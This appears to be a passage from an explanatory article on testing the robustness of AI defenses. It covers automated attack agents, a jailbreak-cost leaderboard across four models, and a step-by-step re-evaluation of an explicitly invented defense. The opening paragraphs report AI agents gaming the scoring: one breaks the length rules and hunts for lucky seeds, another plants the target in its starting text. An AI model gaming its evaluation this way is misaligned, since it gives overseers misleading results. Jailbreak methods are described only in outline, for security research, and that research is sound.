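Some agents also improved their scores by cheating. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it made the attack text longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. This lowered the training loss but did not improve the attack on the held-out requests.

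GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that testing on held-out targets could not detect. The attack text was longer than the target, so the agent put the target into the starting text. This worked equally well on new random targets and gave a test loss of 0.04, far better than Claude's 0.26. On Meta-SecAlign, however, the method did worse than the best tuned older attack. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent not to use the shortcut again.

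Evaluators who use agents therefore need to check the results independently of the agents' code, as with the saved images in the ensemble dispute. A test on a different task can also expose methods that exploit the scoring.

*Claudini* argues that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum for any credible robustness claim. This minimum is reasonable because a successful attack refutes a claim whether a person or an agent wrote the attack. The required computation is also modest. The largest budget in these tests was 10¹⁸ operations per attack, about 40 minutes on one data-centre GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

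### A day on a GPU cluster

Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve language-model defenses in 2025, argue against any limit on the attacker's computation. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with modern encryption. But if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours, they write, it does not provide "true complexity-theoretic security". This doesn't mean such a defense is useless, since needing a day on a cluster would still put off some attackers.

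The attacker's type of access also affects whether a given computing budget is practical. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token text. A company might notice that many queries from one customer, but someone who has downloaded the model can run them in private and pays only for hardware.

### The price of a jailbreak

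Others measure security by the resources an attack requires, such as time, which Davies (2025) used in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had broken every system it tested, but for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Success rates alone would not have shown this improvement, because they would have been 100% both times.

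*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of an attack in dollars. Their organisation, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

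They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five domains. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
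|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

The two low prices depend on how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues also used a more detailed formula that gives less weight to near-identical jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one is reliable. It gave $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the cheap first test, Gemini's cost rose to between $1,900 and $6,200. The models ranked in the same order under every setting they tried. All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Skill also matters a great deal, since 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

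None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

#### What it means that two models held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in the sense that none of the 1,500 reached a 75% success rate in any domain. An attack that worked on half of the requests would not have counted, even though an attacker may need only one answer.

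The attacks were also static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's answers, which Nasr and colleagues used to break defenses that had resisted static tests. Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard and write that passing it does not show that a model is secure.

The $14,000 figure comes from a statistical limit because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. An attacker drawing from the same collection would therefore need more than 300 tries on average. The calculation does not cover attacks from outside the collection. The detailed estimates use the same $14,200 limit for every model and domain without a success, so we can't use it to tell which of the two models is stronger.

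Judging errors could have hidden some jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful only if three automated judges agreed that the answer was harmful and relevant, and they missed 23.6% of the successes identified by human labelers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the test. The miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown because the human-labeled sample contained no successful attacks on either. That sample included 100 randomly chosen answers from an earlier version of each, so the lack of successes supports the conclusion that attacks on these systems rarely worked.

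The test covers the whole service, including any filters around the model. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Claude's service blocked all of them before the model produced an answer. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the model would behave without its filters. The leaderboard also scores only harmful requests, so it does not penalize a service for refusing harmless ones.

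#### Later tests

Other organisations have used different measures to test some of the models released since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. These results can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because one successful attempt is not a universal jailbreak.

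Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched on 1 December, that tests whether models' refusals hold under common attack techniques and whether the models answer harmless requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading the jailbreaks themselves. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade would depend on what new abilities a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A cheap jailbreak may yield nothing useful, so the grade would add information that an attack's price leaves out.

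### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that worst-case tests may prepare defenders for attackers who don't exist. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), their team from industry and academia could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in a real attack. Their objection is that nobody would carry out the attack, whereas Fort had asked whether a successful attack always shows a real error by the model.

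The argument is strongest for systems that watch a network for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and that its operators don't let them query it. An attacker also can't change measurements of network traffic as freely as pixels, because the measurements depend on one another. The practical threat is a simple change made without any knowledge of the model. Most defenses against gradient attacks would then take substantial resources but prevent little. Making a model robust can also reduce its performance on ordinary inputs, as it does for image classifiers.

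*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had also questioned whether the standard threat model fits real deployments, and noted that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples. A defender who spends the whole budget defending against small perturbations may remain vulnerable to those methods.

One reply is that evaluators use gradients to find weaknesses efficiently, and that attackers can find many of the same weaknesses without them. People in Nasr and colleagues' contest broke every scenario without gradients, and FAR.AI broke two leading models without them. Evaluators can also test a more realistic attacker directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best, as well as one who uses gradients.

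Past behavior may also be a poor guide to future attacks, because criminals have little reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works, and agents are making difficult methods cheaper. However, *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse of its attacks as limited because they require access to the model's gradients. These points justify worst-case tests as a way to find weaknesses, but they don't show that every operator should pay to fix each one.

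### Matching the test to the claim

Researchers should claim that a method makes models robust only if those models withstand adaptive attacks that use ample computation and full knowledge of the defense, because other people may use the method in settings its inventors did not expect, against attackers with more resources. The same standard suits a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't limit queries or keep filters in place.

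The price or time needed for an attack is more informative when the claim is about a particular service that can block users and repair weaknesses. The claim should state the attacker's skill and tools, what counts as success, and the date of the test. It should also separate the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of using one, since later attackers may get the jailbreak for free. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe, even a price of $14,000 is little protection against a well-funded group.

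Fixed collections of attacks are useful for comparing products and for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, because they are cheap to repeat and put every model through the same tests. Failing one is strong evidence of a weakness, but passing is weaker evidence of robustness if the attacks were in the model's training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

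## Late 2026: re-running an earlier evaluation step by step

By late 2026, re-running a robustness test rarely requires a new idea. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a corrected re-test, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) call the task "mainly an exercise in rigorously applying known techniques". The order of the steps still matters, because a careless re-run can also produce a wrong number.

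Mosaic is a defense invented for this example, and **all its figures are invented too**. It rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels, repairs the image with a small network, and passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Nothing in it is random. Its paper reports 65% robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at the usual bound of 8/255. The attack was 50-step PGD, which used BPDA for the rounding and kept any adversarial example it found.

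### Choosing a claim

A claim is more important if other researchers build on it or a company relies on the defense. It is more likely to be wrong if nobody has tried an adaptive attack. Talluri ranks open problems in robustness testing by multiplying three scores from 1 to 5, and the same method can rank claims. If Mosaic scores 4 for influence, 3 for deployment and 5 for the lack of an adaptive attack, its total is 60. A more famous defense that others have already attacked and nobody deploys might get 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. These scores are rough judgments, so they can't decide between claims with similar totals.

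If the code or the trained model is missing, the re-run usually stops here, because the evaluator would be testing a reconstruction. This obstacle is common. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. They found no code for 60% of the papers, and 56% of the code they did find would not run within the hour they allowed for setting up and debugging each codebase. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that only 20% of the code tested in the 2023 study gave the published results.

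Defenders who share nothing are the least likely to have their claims re-tested. When evaluators choose claims because they look doubtful, the failure rate among those claims is also weak evidence about defenses in general.

### Fixing the claim and reproducing the figure

The evaluator next writes the claim as one testable sentence. For Mosaic, the claim is that the released model correctly classifies 65% of the 1,000 images under any change of up to 8/255 by a fully informed attacker. If the paper states no threat model and its authors won't supply one, the evaluator can't test the claim.

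The claim being tested has to refer to a particular model. The highest figures for the ensemble defense came from larger models that its designers had not released. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model with the public code and reproduced the lower figure listed in the code repository, 61.8% on CIFAR-10.

The evaluator also records the exact version of the code, the model file and the software libraries, because a different version may not reproduce the published results. For example, Carlini ran the reference attack on the fourth version of Sabre's code and measured 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the paper had reported 93%. He concluded that this version could not have produced the published results. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps then reduced accuracy to 4%.

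Research code should run in an isolated environment. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani (2026) scanned 1,388 sets of published research materials with automated tools and judged 44.8% of the warnings reviewed, not of the projects, to be relevant to security. Checking users' complaints on GitHub can save time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) use these complaints in *ReproRepo* as a record of what blocks reproduction. AI agents can also do some of the setup. In Heye and colleagues' tests, an agent prepared 28% of the projects that people had managed to run.

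Mosaic's code gives 64.8%, which is close enough, since PGD's random starting points can change the result on a few images. If it had given 80% or 40%, the evaluator would stop and ask the developers about the difference. An unexplained mismatch shows only that the result could not be reproduced, not that the defense is weak. A match also proves little about robustness because, as Olszewski and colleagues point out, errors in the original code carry over into any reproduction that uses it.

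### Cheap checks

Before designing an attack, the evaluator uses the 2019 checklist to look for impossible results. Mosaic fails two of the checks. A one-step attack leaves accuracy at 60.3%, lower than the 50-step attack leaves it, and accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 34%, when it should be no better than guessing. In the test with planted adversarial examples, the original attack finds only 41% of them.

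A language model can help with the first reading. Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and images from the Sabre paper, pointed it to specific results, and asked what was concerning. It identified both the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack. Sabre's designers objected that such models often make factual errors and should not judge papers. Carlini had checked both answers himself, and it is reasonable to use a model if someone checks its answers this way.

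An evaluator with little time could stop here and publish the failed checks, which show that Mosaic's 65% is unreliable but don't give the correct figure. If Mosaic had passed every check, its robustness would still be unconfirmed, and the evaluator would go straight to the adaptive attack.

### Repairing the code

The evaluator first makes all the repairs needed for the program to do what the paper describes, one at a time, and records the result after each. The evaluator then tries stronger attacks, which go beyond what the original evaluators claimed to have tried.

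| Change to Mosaic's test (each added to the ones above) | Type | Images still correct, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 648 |
| Return any adversarial example found, instead of the last image | Repair | 629 |
| Use BPDA only for the rounding, instead of the whole cleaning stage | Repair | 541 |
| Compare logits directly in the loss | Stronger attack | 507 |
| Take 500 steps instead of 50 | Stronger attack | 478 |
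| Use a gradual ramp for the rounding when computing gradients | Stronger attack | 462 |

Mosaic's paper should have reported 54.1%, the figure after the repairs, for its own experiment. The 65% was an error, and the developers can confirm this without agreeing on which attacks are fair. Anyone who reused their test code may have the same error. The further fall to 46.2% indicates that the original test, even if run correctly, would have overestimated Mosaic's robustness because its attack was too weak.

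Sabre and the ensemble defense are examples of the two cases. Removing one faulty wrapper from Sabre's code reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 5%, and increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 reduced it to 0%, so nearly all of the drop came from the repair. Zhang and colleagues reported no coding error in the ensemble's original test. They lowered the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.8% to 54.0% with a 500-step PGD attack, then to 32.6% by attacking a version that simply averaged the predictions. Averaging gradients over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

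The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes. Running all four combinations of code and attack makes this visible for Mosaic:

| | Published attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Released code | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| Repaired code | 54.1% | 46.2% |

The repairs lower accuracy by 10.7 points under the published attack and by 15.3 points under the adaptive one, because the faulty gradients had also weakened the stronger attack. An evaluator who started with the adaptive attack would have seen a drop in accuracy of only 3.3 points and might have concluded that Mosaic was robust.

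If the repairs alone had reduced accuracy to zero, the evaluator could have skipped the adaptive attack and gone on to verify the images.

### Designing the adaptive attack

The evaluator asks how each component might stop an attack without removing the adversarial examples. In Mosaic, the rounding is the obvious candidate. Any new attack must first succeed on a model known to be weak.

Some useful methods temporarily go outside the permitted range. In one of their attacks on the ensemble, Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 3ε for the first 30% of the steps, 2ε for the next 30%, and ε for the rest. Accuracy fell from 16.4% to 15.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation in their tests.

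The evaluator sets the budget in advance and reports it. For Mosaic, doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 does not change the result, so more steps are unlikely to help. If accuracy had instead stayed near 65% after several quite different attacks, all of which had found the planted examples, the claim would have held up, although only a mathematical proof could fully establish Mosaic's robustness. In that case, the evaluator should publish the result with the attacks and the budget.

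### Verifying the images and reporting the result

A separate script now checks the saved images against the original data and the unmodified defense. If any image exceeds the bound, the evaluator corrects the attack and repeats the count. The original authors can also check the saved images. Carlini sent Sabre's designers adversarial examples, but reports that they would not test the examples despite several requests.

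The evaluator then counts the worst result for each image. The adaptive attack leaves 462 images correctly classified, and images transferred from an attack on Mosaic's classifier without the cleaning stage leave 503. Only 438 are classified correctly under both, so measured robust accuracy is 43.8%. The transferred images succeeded in 24 cases where the adaptive attack failed, which suggests the true figure may be lower. For the ensemble, Zhang and colleagues combined two attacks that separately reduced accuracy to 11.3% and 13.8%, and together reduced it to 10.9%.

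Testing a randomized defense requires repeated runs and a scoring rule chosen beforehand. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times. They also attacked images that the model had already misclassified, because it might classify them correctly on another run.

For 438 of 1,000 images, the 95% interval is 40.8% to 46.9%, far below the original 65%.

The last step compares Mosaic with its own classifier without the cleaning stage. This is a fairer baseline than the one in Mosaic's paper, a separately trained network that kept only 39% accuracy. Under equally strong attacks, the plain classifier keeps 45.2% accuracy and Mosaic keeps 43.8%. Mosaic alone is correct on 37 images and the plain classifier alone on 51, which gives the classifier a lead of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.2. The cleaning stage therefore adds no measurable robustness, and Mosaic's remaining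 accuracy under attack comes from adversarial training.

Sabre did poorly in a similar comparison. One version of it turned every MNIST pixel black or white, and attacks on that version succeeded 21% of the time. A 2017 paper had reported a 13% attack success rate for that step alone.

### What changes for a language-model defense

For a language-model defense, the claim must include the model version, the date, the system message and the number of attempts allowed. If the company has since changed the model, the evaluator may be unable to reproduce the original figure and should report a new measurement instead. The script replays the saved text through the complete system and confirms that the attacker wrote only where the threat model allows, which takes the place of checking a pixel bound. People then read a sample of the answers to check the judge. The baseline is the same model under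 the same attack with the defense switched off.

### Contact with the original authors

Contacting the original authors is most useful before the re-evaluation is published, when they can still point out a wrong setting. The faulty reimplementation of stochastic activation pruning went uncorrected for two years, while Fort's message about the ensemble attack led to an agreed correction within three weeks. The evaluator can send the authors the code changes and saved images, set a date for a reply, and publish the reply with the results.

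A reply may also show that the authors meant a narrower claim. Sabre's paper described the defense as robust to adaptive attacks. Its designers told Carlini that they meant attacks that choose the best of several existing methods for each input, and that attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them. He is right about the threat model, but evaluators should settle the exact claim early to avoid such disagreements.

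The only evidence here is from individual cases. No study appears to have measured how often evaluators contact the original authors or how often doing so prevents an error.

### Artifact review

Security conferences increasingly check a paper's artifacts (its code, data and other materials). For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required authors to share their artifacts or justify not sharing them as a condition of acceptance. It requires a permanent archive rather than GitHub, where authors can change the code later. IEEE S&P, the conference that had accepted Sabre, kept artifact review optional.

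Reviewers can award three badges. According to secartifacts, a website that publishes the rules and results, the "available" badge does not depend on correctness. The "functional" badge means that the code is complete, documented and working. For the "reproduced" badge, reviewers must obtain the paper's main results within an allowed tolerance.

| Conference, 2026 | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
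|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | 56 | 46 | 37 |
| NDSS | 112 | 97 | 70 |

A missing badge does not always mean a failed check, since at IEEE S&P, for example, authors choose which badges to apply for.

None of the badges requires a strong attack. Mosaic's released code produces 64.8%, so Mosaic could earn all three. Heye and colleagues warn that reviews focused on re-running code often miss flaws in the method. Reviewers of defense papers could catch more of these flaws by also running the planted-example test, which takes little extra work once the code runs.

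Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often authors shared code after review committees began in 2020, but reviewed code ran more often than other code. Their data end in 2022, before USENIX made sharing a condition of acceptance. Even good artifacts can become outdated. FICS's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) describes an award-winning study of website cookies in which 14.9% of the original web addresses no longer worked.

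The largest recent effort in machine learning, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, used AI coding agents to try to reproduce the major claims of papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's verdict is weak evidence. When a paper claims that a defense is robust, "verified" may mean only that the original attack failed again.

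### Correcting the published record

The largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper or force a retraction, and leave the decision to the paper's authors, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Critics can write a separate paper, a blog post or a public comment, but readers of the original may never see it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples with only 2% as many citations as the original. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal because few peer-reviewed studies of such critiques exist.

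In a paper published at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a conference track for refutations and critiques. The criticized authors could take part in the review.

NeurIPS has since opened two routes for re-evaluations, though neither matches the proposal exactly. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* set up one of them, an official track at the 2026 conference, which runs from 6 to 13 December. A paper must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it does not appear in the conference proceedings. It must also concern work published since 2025, which excludes DiffPure, Sabre and most other re-tested defenses.

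The second route, the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets, suits older defenses better because it sets no such date limit. It invites audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, as well as negative results, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings. Neither call mentions adding a notice to the original paper, so a reader who finds only the old figure would still not learn that it was wrong. For image classifiers, RobustBench partly fills this gap by listing the best known accuracy.

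### Why researchers publish few re-evaluations

The estimate of one re-evaluation for every ten defense papers dates from 2019, and there appears to be no newer count. Re-evaluation is slow. Olszewski and colleagues spent about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing on their study, even though they designed no attacks.

Re-running an evaluation also brings little credit. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of its reproducibility track, acknowledges that the field rewards novelty and that reproducibility studies offer no new method or record score. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a paper on a new training method had used a badly tuned baseline. The researcher reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it. As attacks come to rely on known techniques, re-evaluations may become even harder to present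 as new research.

Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these obstacles matters. AI agents could reduce the labour, but someone would still have to check their results, and the problem of credit would remain.
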